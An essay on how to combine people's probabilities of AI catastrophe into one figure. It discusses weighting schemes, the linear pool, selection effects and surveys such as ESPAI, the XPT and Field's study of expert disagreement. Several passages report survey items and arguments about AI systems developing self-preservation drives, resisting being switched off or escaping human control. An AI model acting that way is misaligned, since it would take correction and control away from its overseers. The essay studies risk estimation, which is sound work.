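# Whose probabilities should count in an aggregate estimate of AI catastrophe

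## What an aggregate estimate of AI catastrophe is made of

An aggregate estimate of AI catastrophe is a single probability that combines many people's judgements of how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Research groups collect these judgements by surveying AI researchers, running forecasting tournaments or polling the public, and then average them in some way. Answers range from almost zero to near certainty, so the result depends heavily on whom they ask and how much weight they give each answer.

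The subject reached the general news in September 2026. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that on 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), followed with a post on X. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and putting the chance at ">10% within the next decade".

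Two days after the resignation, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, had backed the warning. But Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030, according to Hong (2026) in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Others objected to the number itself. Gold (2026) argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one.

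A reader can judge a lone figure like Hubinger's only by the standing of the person who gives it. A pooled figure would show, among other things, whether Hubinger's estimate is typical. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people estimated various threats to humanity. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the highest median estimate in any group for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 4.75%, and that answers within nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%. Hubinger's figure is more than twice that median, for a much shorter period. The tournament estimates are four years old, and opinions may have changed since.

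Pooling can also cancel errors. If some people guess too high and others too low, their average is closer to the truth than most of the guesses. But pooling cannot cancel an error that everybody shares. Shendruk goes further and argues that an average of baseless numbers is itself baseless.

### Credences, p(doom) and three different outcomes

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. Hubinger's credence in human extinction within ten years is above 0.1. Such a number is often read as a betting rate. Someone with a credence of 0.1 thinks odds of nine to one against are fair, although nobody could collect a winning bet on human extinction. This credence can't be calculated from observed frequencies, as the risk of a plane crash can, because nobody has a sample of civilisations that built advanced AI. Gold calls figures like Hubinger's "subjective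 credences built mostly from priors and judgment". Priors are the beliefs a person holds before looking at new evidence.

The informal name for someone's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is p(doom). It has no fixed definition. Some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, as Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out before listing estimates that go up to the 99.99% of the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Three outcomes need separate names:

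- Extinction: everyone dies.
- Disempowerment: humanity permanently loses control of its future.
- Catastrophe: a large share of people die, which in the forecasting studies means more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

These outcomes overlap. If everyone dies within five years, more than 10% have died, so a consistent person cannot think extinction of that kind likelier than catastrophe over the same period. Either disempowerment or catastrophe can happen without the other. People might lose control of their future without anyone dying, and a pandemic that an AI system helped to design might kill a billion people and leave the survivors in charge. Christiano's statement in support of Hubinger, as Chivers quotes it, concerned "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which is closer to disempowerment than to extinction. In *How worried should we be about extinction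 risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses "x-risk" only for extinction by AI. Vaguer wordings are common. Benthall (2026) takes the title phrase of *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from the AI researcher Samuel Marks and reasonably asks which outcomes are similarly bad.

Two people can therefore give different figures without disagreeing, and one person can give several, as Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of neural networks, has done. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton as giving a 10% chance that AI systems will "wipe out humanity in the next 20 years", and as putting "the existential threat" above 50%, with no time limit. In August 2026 Hinton gave CNN a range of 10% to 20%. Scribner listed that range as a p(doom), then two weeks later, in a report on Huang's reply, described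 it as the chance of "societal collapse". Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is making a wild guess.

Time limits matter as much as outcomes. If the risk is the same every year, a probability p over T years corresponds to 1 − (1 − p)^(10/T) over ten years. Hinton's 10% over twenty years becomes about 5% per decade, roughly half of Hubinger's minimum, although both men said "10%". Gowers remarks that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position in some circles; at a constant rate, that is 51% over ten years. The assumption of constant risk is surely wrong in detail, since many people who give these numbers expect the danger to jump when AI reaches general human-level ability. But it is good enough to show that percentages with different deadlines cannot be compared directly.

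Huang's estimate of zero was about 2030, while Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036, so a person could agree with both. Shendruk obscures this difference by restating Hubinger's deadline as 2030. Reports can also add conditions to an estimate. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported that Hubinger considered current risks low and saw a 10% chance of extinction "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's quoted estimate contains no such condition, and the chance of disaster if nobody takes precautions is normally higher than the overall chance.

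Sometimes estimates conflict even though they are worded differently. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock in which AI systems make the forecasts. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. That outcome is less severe than extinction, and 2050 is well after Hubinger's deadline of 2036. If the systems are consistent, they must therefore put the chance of extinction by 2036 below 5%, which contradicts Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%.

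Scribner also reports a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030. That is about 40 times the AI systems' 0.5% for the same deadline. But "catastrophic harm" may cover events far smaller than a billion deaths, so a reader who has only the two percentages cannot tell how much of the gap is disagreement about the future.

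### The choices behind an aggregate

Once the organisers have fixed the outcome, the deadline and any conditions, they still have four choices to make.

People who produce an aggregate estimate choose a population, the group whose probabilities they want. The research group AI Impacts surveys authors at leading AI venues in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

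They choose how to reach that population, but they only partly control who ends up in the sample, because people decide for themselves whether to reply. If people who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about AI risk, or more likely to have entered the field, the sample will contain too many worried people. This is a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when people's views affect whether they are in the sample. It can also run the other way, if people who find the question silly are more eager to say so.

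The people who produce an aggregate estimate choose a weight for each person's or group's probability. The weight is that probability's share of influence on the aggregate, and the weights sum to 1.

Finally, they choose a summary statistic, usually the mean or the median, which can differ widely when a few people give very high answers.

### The linear pool

The standard way to combine credences is the linear pool, which is a weighted arithmetic average:

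P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Here p₁ is the first person's credence, w₁ is that person's weight, and so on for all n people. An ordinary survey average gives each person a weight of 1/n. This treats individuals equally but favours groups with more respondents, because a group's total weight is its share of the sample. If ninety respondents come from one group and ten from another, the first group gets 90% of the weight and the second gets 10%, whether or not the organiser considered this.

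Suppose ninety people each put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and ten people each put it at 40%. If every person counts equally, the aggregate estimate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%. If the organiser instead counts the two groups equally, it is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21%. The estimate more than triples, even though nobody has changed their mind, because each of the ten now has nine times the influence of each of the ninety.

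| Weighting rule | Weight on the ninety at 2% | Weight on the ten at 40% | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the ninety counts double | 94.7% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Everyone counts the same | 90% | 10% | 5.8% |
| Each of the ten counts triple | 75% | 25% | 11.5% |
| The two groups count the same | 50% | 50% | 21% |

Recruiting more people from one group has the same effect as giving that group more weight, so an organiser who spends an extra week emailing safety researchers is making a weighting decision. Suppose the organiser keeps one person, one vote but finds twenty more people who say 40%. Thirty of the 120 respondents now say 40%, and the average is 11.5%, the same as if the original ten had counted triple.

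Differences in response rates also affect the aggregate. Suppose a survey goes to a full population of 1,800 people who put the probability of catastrophe at 2% and 100 who put it at 40%. If one in twenty of the first group and one in ten of the second reply, the organiser gets ninety answers of 2% and ten of 40%. Those answers average 5.8%, while the average for the whole population is 4.0%. An organiser who knew both response rates could correct this by counting each of the ninety answers twice. In practice organisers rarely know the rates, because they would have to know what the people who didn't reply think, which is what the survey was meant to find out.

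The linear pool does come with one guarantee. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and measure a credence's error as its squared distance from x. Then

(P − x)² = Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − x)² − Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − P)²

The pool's error equals the weighted average error of its members minus a term for how widely their answers spread around the pool. That term is never negative, so the pool always does at least as well as its members do on average, though it may do worse than the best of them. In the headcount example, if the catastrophe never comes, the pool's error is about 0.003 against a member average of 0.016, but the ninety people at 2% have an error of only 0.0004. If it does come, the pool's error is about 0.89, while the ten people at 40% have an error of 0.36. Either way, one group does much better than the pool. Anyone who weights the members unequally is in effect betting on which group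 that will be.

### Weighting schemes and rival views

Organisers mostly weight respondents equally, by accuracy or by domain expertise. Equal weighting gives every respondent, or every group, the same share. To weight by accuracy, the organiser asks seed questions, whose answers are already known or soon will be, and gives people who score better on these more weight on the question that has no answer yet. Scores depend partly on calibration, which is how closely a person's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated person says 10% on many questions, about one in ten of those events occurs. Weighting by domain expertise gives more influence to people whose training, publications or job bear on the subject, without testing their accuracy. The organiser then has to decide whether the relevant subject is machine learning, AI safety, forecasting or something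 else.

The main views on whose answers should count correspond only loosely to these schemes. Some people would count AI researchers, because they know the technology, and weight them all equally. Others would give extra weight to safety researchers, who work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI, because they have studied this risk in particular. Supporters of proven forecasters value a record of accurate prediction above knowledge of the field. Some people think the general public's estimates carry information that specialists' estimates lack. Others argue on grounds of fairness, not accuracy, that everyone who bears the risk should have a say in the number. Some critics would not pool estimates at all, because they think the numbers are meaningless.

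## The case for counting AI researchers equally

The simplest expert pool gives every AI researcher one vote. Its supporters argue first that researchers build the systems in question and have seen from the inside how fast the work goes and where it gets stuck. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) ranks researchers among the people best placed to make educated guesses about the technology, but warns that such guesses are not a reliable guide to the truth. The paper covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds of AI Impacts' ESPAI survey.

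Surveying many researchers also reduces sampling error. Newspapers quote a few researchers, often the ones with striking views, whereas 2,778 people took part in ESPAI in 2023. When 47% of 1,321 respondents put a risk at 10% or more, the standard error of that share is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with about nine if there were only thirty respondents.

### Choosing people by their papers

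AI Impacts limited its 2023 survey to people who had recently published at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. It wrote to everyone in this group whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 people, and about 15% replied. The reviewers who accepted their papers had in effect chosen who was invited, based on technical work rather than views on AI catastrophe.

An earlier survey shows why that matters. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put the same questions to four groups. They told respondents to assume that machines would one day match human ability in most professions, and then asked how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to the worst option, an existential catastrophe:

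| Group in Müller and Bostrom's survey | Respondents | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 18% |
| Participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 6% |
| Authors among the hundred most cited in AI | 29 | 8% |

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence made up 42% of the sample, and their mean probability of catastrophe was three times that of the most cited authors. The overall mean was 18%, but it would have been 14% if the four groups had been weighted equally. People travel to a conference on artificial general intelligence because they already take the prospect seriously, so recruiting there partly selects for an opinion, whereas someone with a NeurIPS paper on image compression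 could hold any view about extinction.

### Neutrality

The argument for giving each answer equal weight is that a survey's organiser should not favour some researchers over others. Researchers' technical knowledge and large numbers are reasons to survey the whole field, but they do not explain equal weighting, since a survey could go to everyone and still count professors double.

Social choice theorists, who study rules for combining people's views, have a condition for this called anonymity: if two respondents swapped answers, the aggregate should stay the same. In a linear pool, a swap between person i and person j changes the result by

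(wᵢ − wⱼ)(pⱼ − pᵢ)

This is zero for all possible answers only if wᵢ = wⱼ. The same holds for every pair, so a linear pool that satisfies anonymity must give each of the n respondents a weight of 1/n.

An organiser who rejects anonymity, and so can weight respondents unequally, has a lot of freedom over the result. Depending on the weights, a linear pool can take any value between the lowest answer and the highest, and ESPAI's answers ranged from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism. An organiser who had seen the answers could choose a result and then justify the weights that produce it. Such a suspicion is plausible for ESPAI because its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also pay for work on AI risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, so the organisers had little reason to please anyone. Equal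 weighting is a better answer because it prevents this kind of adjustment even if the organisers are biased.

Equal weighting counts a doctoral student with one co-authored paper as much as a Turing Award winner, but it gives no weight to people outside the surveyed population, who may include engineers at companies that keep their research secret. Within the field, though, the exact boundary seems to matter little. AI Impacts invited authors from only two venues in 2022 and from six in 2023, and Grace and colleagues found that authors from the original two held very similar opinions to the full sample. Seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes, so an organiser who counted professors double would probably get much the same median.

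### What respondents were asked to estimate

ESPAI approaches the risk from AI twice. Respondents first read a definition of high-level machine intelligence, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They then assume that such machines will exist at some point, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity:

- extremely good, with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example
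- on balance good
- more or less neutral
- on balance bad
- extremely bad, with human extinction as the example

Every respondent gets this question, which AI Impacts adopted for the 2016 survey and has kept since. But "extremely bad" is vague. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, came to think so too, which is why the 2022 survey also had questions that mention extinction explicitly (Grace 2022).

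Near the end of the survey, each respondent gets one of these, assigned at random. All versions ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause and the deadline:

- The general version asks about future AI advances causing this outcome, with no time limit.
- The control version asks about human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing it.
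- The hundred-year version repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years". AI Impacts introduced it in 2023.

In 2023 about half the respondents got the general version and a quarter got each of the other two. AI Impacts reports that 95% of respondents answered one of the three. Some critics mistakenly concluded from the 655 answers to the hundred-year version that most respondents had skipped the subject. Because assignment was random, any difference between answers to the versions comes from the wording or chance, not from different sorts of people choosing different questions.

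Every version of the question combines extinction with disempowerment, and AI Impacts concedes that it does not know how respondents divided their probability between the two. Some respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind. Any comparison of these answers with a forecast of literal extinction therefore needs a caveat.

### The answers from 2016 to 2023

| Question | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 |
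|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment: general version | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment: control version | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment: hundred-year version | not asked | not asked | 655 | 5% | 41% |

In 2016, when 352 researchers took part, the median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5%. Many people answer in round numbers, and a median can stay at 5% while opinion shifts on either side of it. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both later surveys.

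In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Grace noted that a quarter of the 2022 respondents put that chance at zero.

The typical AI researcher in 2023 was much less worried than Hubinger, who gave more than 10% to everyone dying within ten years. Double-digit estimates were common in the field, with 47% of researchers giving 10% or more on the general version of the question, but their answers covered disempowerment as well as extinction and had no deadline.

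The mean of the 1,321 answers to the general version is 16.2%, far above the median of 5%, because a minority gave very high answers. Both statistics treat all respondents alike, so neutrality between respondents is not a reason to report one over the other.

Grace and colleagues mention another survey, which Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019 among researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences that ESPAI used in 2022. The 524 participants gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2%, less than half of ESPAI's figure. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% of 327 respondents agreed. A defender of the headcount can reasonably say that all of these surveys find substantial concern, although they differ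 on how much.

AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024, but its FAQ, which dates from around the time the journal article appeared, still lists those results as "coming soon". The latest published answers are from 2023 and are now three years old.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a more recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 35% said that somewhat or much slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Support for a slowdown may have grown, but the two questions differ too much to establish a trend. Policy preferences also can't be pooled with probability estimates, because a researcher who puts the risk at 2% may favour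 a slowdown that another, who puts it at 20%, thinks would only help a less careful rival.

### Does the wording raise the numbers?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes his complaint that many of them come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He argues that such questions promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The article also points out that respondents were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which a sceptic may regard as a large part of what is in dispute.

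That instruction probably does not inflate the figures by itself. The three extinction versions contain no such assumption, yet more people gave 10% or more on each of them than on the question that contains it. But respondents answer the five-way question first, so it could still influence their answers to the extinction versions.

AI Impacts has replied to the broader worry that the survey dwells on extinction. It says half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before anything mentioned extinction from AI. It also tested the questions on people who talked through their reasoning aloud. The first defence is weaker than it sounds, because one of the eleven scenarios respondents rated was a powerful AI system whose wrongly set goals cause a catastrophe, so those questions were not a neutral introduction.

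AI Impacts' best evidence is that four differently worded questions produced medians of 5% or 10%. In both 2022 and 2023, the median was twice as high for extinction through loss of control of AI as for extinction caused by AI in general. A consistent person cannot give the first a higher probability, because it is one way for the second to happen, but the discrepancy may mean little. Grace called it weird and suggested that the median happened to lie near the divide between people who say 5% and people who say 10%. The 2023 figures support this explanation. On the general question 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, and on the control question 51% did. That four-point difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%, and it could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 2.4 points with samples of this size. Or perhaps naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine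 and so seem more likely.

The means are harder to reconcile. Extinction and permanent disempowerment surely belong among extremely bad outcomes. Let E be extinction or disempowerment caused by AI, and H the arrival of high-level machine intelligence. Then

P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)

where P(E | H) means the probability of E if H happens. If AI is at least as dangerous with high-level machine intelligence as without it, then P(E) cannot exceed P(E | H), which in turn cannot exceed the probability of an extremely bad outcome given H. The average answer to the general version should therefore be no higher than the average for extremely bad outcomes. In 2023 it was 16.2% against 9%, from random samples of the same population. So the wording of the question nearly doubled the equal-weight pool. AI Impacts can fairly call its result robust if the result is the median, but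 not if it is the mean.

A related objection is that people who have no practice with small probabilities may say 5% when they mean something like "very unlikely, but not impossible". In the XPT's survey of the public, respondents who first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X" gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower than others did. AI Impacts responds that a person whose real guess was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. It also notes that ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the social impact of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher figures than those who had not, although they had had more time to correct such a mistake. The rounding argument is convincing for anyone who has a real guess, but less so for a researcher who had never considered the question before the survey, because they may have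 no figure to round.

### Can AI researchers forecast this?

Grace and colleagues raise the most serious doubt themselves. They write that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and that specialists in other fields have often forecast poorly. The answers also differ so widely that most must be far from the truth.

Answers to the survey's timing questions are direct evidence of error. In 2023 AI Impacts gave some respondents a probability and asked for the year, and gave others a year and asked for the probability. The first group expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, and the second within 34 years. The pooled forecast also gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach a 50% chance that they could do every occupation until 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection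 of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

One of AI Impacts' several replies is that an average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate. But when a change of wording moves a whole group of respondents in the same direction, it produces a shared error that averaging cannot cancel, even if another 20,000 authors were invited.

The FAQ also argues that governments already rely on somebody's guess when they decide whether to speed up or regulate AI, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whichever official has to decide. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants no numbers at all, but a weaker one to someone who would prefer a different group's numbers.

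AI Impacts' remaining reply assumes the least about its respondents, only that they report their beliefs honestly. People used to say that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, which would be reassuring if true. The survey disproves this even if researchers forecast badly. Equal weighting is plainly right for this purpose, because the aim is to describe the field and each researcher is one member of it. Using the same average to estimate the risk also requires assuming that researchers' errors mostly cancel out, and their answers about timing are evidence against that.

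## The case for weighting those who study the risk

Some people think building AI and judging what it may do to humanity are separate skills, so they would give extra weight to people who have studied how advanced AI could fail catastrophically, even though such people are a small part of the field.

Yampolskiy (2021) argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* that AI researchers specialise in areas such as computer vision or pattern recognition, and that expertise in one area doesn't carry over to others, including safety. A software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert, and someone who knows everything about cement may not know where a building's emergency exits should go. Yampolskiy adds that people with questions about cancer listen to oncologists and ignore lawyers, yet web developers and psychologists get a hearing in debates about AI safety.

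Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes a similar comparison in *AI Timelines*, where he discusses when AI will transform the world. He argues that relying only on AI researchers to forecast this is like relying on solar energy companies, or oil companies, to forecast climate change. Such companies have useful knowledge, but predicting where a technology will lead is a different job from developing it.

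The comparison with oil companies raises the question of motive as well as skill. Yampolskiy argues that AI developers' careers, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed development, and he compares them to tobacco companies, which spent years assuring the public that cigarettes were safe. But safety researchers also have an interest, because their funding depends on other people thinking the danger is worth studying. A researcher who decided that the risk was negligible would probably have to find other work. An organiser has reason to distrust the motives of both groups, so the case for specialists has to rest on what they know.

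The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks, because oncologists find out whether their patients recover and security specialists learn from break-ins, but no AI system has yet destroyed a civilisation for researchers to learn from. In their survey *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared work on the safety of human-level AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. They reply that safety researchers have already published a great deal, and that AI systems are already in use and available to study. This answers the objection that the work is impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone's probability of extinction is accurate.

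A more modest defence is that specialists at least know the arguments. Someone who has never considered why an AI system might resist being switched off is guessing without knowing some of the main arguments for and against catastrophe.

### How well AI researchers know the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested whether AI experts know these arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about 10%. Most recipients had written papers for the NeurIPS conference. Field also contacted about 100 doctoral students in machine learning, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

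Respondents rated their familiarity with four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety:

| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning algorithms | methods by which computers learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
| Markov random fields | a way to model how many variables depend on each other | 41% |
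| Empirical risk minimisation | choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data | 43% |
| AI alignment problem | how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying in operation | 63% |
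| Coherent extrapolated volition | the proposal that AI should aim for what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

The figure for instrumental convergence helps the specialists' case most, because many arguments for catastrophe depend on that idea. Field overstates respondents' unfamiliarity with it, though, by claiming in the abstract that only 21% had heard of the concept, when 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Some of the gap between the two halves of the table also comes from the choice of terms, since four in ten respondents barely knew two of the machine learning concepts either. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. In the survey, 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

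Field also asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5, and found two clusters of opinion. People in the "AI as controllable tool" cluster tend to believe that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risk is overstated. People in the "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster expect AI systems to have self-preservation drives and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Those who leaned towards the tool view knew fewer safety terms and wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner.

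The clusters are overlapping tendencies. Across the sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Field reports no probabilities, so these answers cannot go into a linear pool.

### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field found that people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it.

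A correlation of −0.23 only weakly supports that. Its square is about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in answers. If all 111 people answered both questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05. The 15% is about four people out of 26.

A handful of safety researchers could also have produced most of the correlation. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are whole numbers of sevenths, so they probably come from just seven people. If a share q of the sample differs from everyone else by Δx in familiarity and Δy in opinion, that difference alone produces a correlation of

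r = q(1 − q) × Δx × Δy / (σₓσᵧ)

where σₓ and σᵧ are the standard deviations of the two answers. Field's figures give q ≈ 0.08, Δy ≈ −1.8 and σᵧ ≈ 1.2. Suppose the safety researchers rated their familiarity two points higher than other people did on the five-step scale, and that σₓ is 1.3. Then r is about −0.17, even if familiarity makes no difference at all among the other respondents. The same calculation within the academics alone would be a much better test.

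Even a solid correlation would not show whether studying the risk makes people worried or attracts people who already are. In a small experiment within Field's survey, each respondent read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, the control, was a WIRED article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. One might expect a larger shift if ignorance of the arguments were the main source of scepticism. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, and a five-minute excerpt conveys much less than knowledge of the literature would.

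ESPAI respondents who had thought more about the subject gave modestly higher estimates. This agrees with Field's result and does not depend on recruits from a safety fellowship. But Grace and colleagues report that only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. So when an organiser counts AI researchers equally, roughly nine in ten of the estimates come from people who, by their own account, have not studied the question in depth.

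### Informed researchers who disagree

If unfamiliarity caused most of the disagreement, researchers who had all thought about the same danger should largely agree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would design better AI systems, each generation faster than the last, until the process no longer needed people.

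The interviewers invited 182 researchers, and 25 accepted. They found seven of the 25 by searching for relevant papers, eight through conference workshops on related subjects, and ten through referrals and professional contacts. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

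Among the participants, staff at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that does AI research, while academics more often expected obstacles that only conceptual breakthroughs would remove, and were more sceptical of explosive growth. A former employee of a frontier company attributed the difference to watching progress from the inside, where earlier objections had "just turned out to be false". A professor said that academics are rewarded for scepticism, and a doctoral student said that anyone who raises the subject risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Other participants pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that the companies need to impress investors.

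Most of these explanations concern the pressures on each group, so they don't settle which group is right. The exception is that people inside a company see systems before the public does. That is a good reason to give them more weight on how fast AI will improve over the next year or two, but a weaker reason to trust them on whether the result will be extinction. The comparison is also based on a few people in each group, and the interviewers did not choose them at random.

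### What the specialists estimate

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders in the field. Its organisers invite people partly because they already take such risks seriously. In February 2026 they surveyed attendees before the event, asking for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34.1%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

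That median is five times the 5% that AI researchers gave in ESPAI for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI, but the summit question did not mention AI. One respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

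Weighting every respondent equally would leave these answers with almost no influence. If an organiser added the 59 specialists to the 1,321 AI researchers who answered ESPAI's general question, and ignored the differences in wording, the mean would rise only from 16.2% to 17.0%. Weighting the two groups equally would raise it to 25%. Supporters of the specialists therefore want to give them extra weight, not just include them.

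Specialists also disagree with each other. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres, or had recently left OpenAI. Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. This outcome is broader than extinction or disempowerment.

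The 44 people who replied gave a mean of 40% and a median of 30%. The mean was 80% among respondents from MIRI and 21% among those from OpenAI. Only five respondents named MIRI as their employer, but without them the overall mean would have been about 35%.

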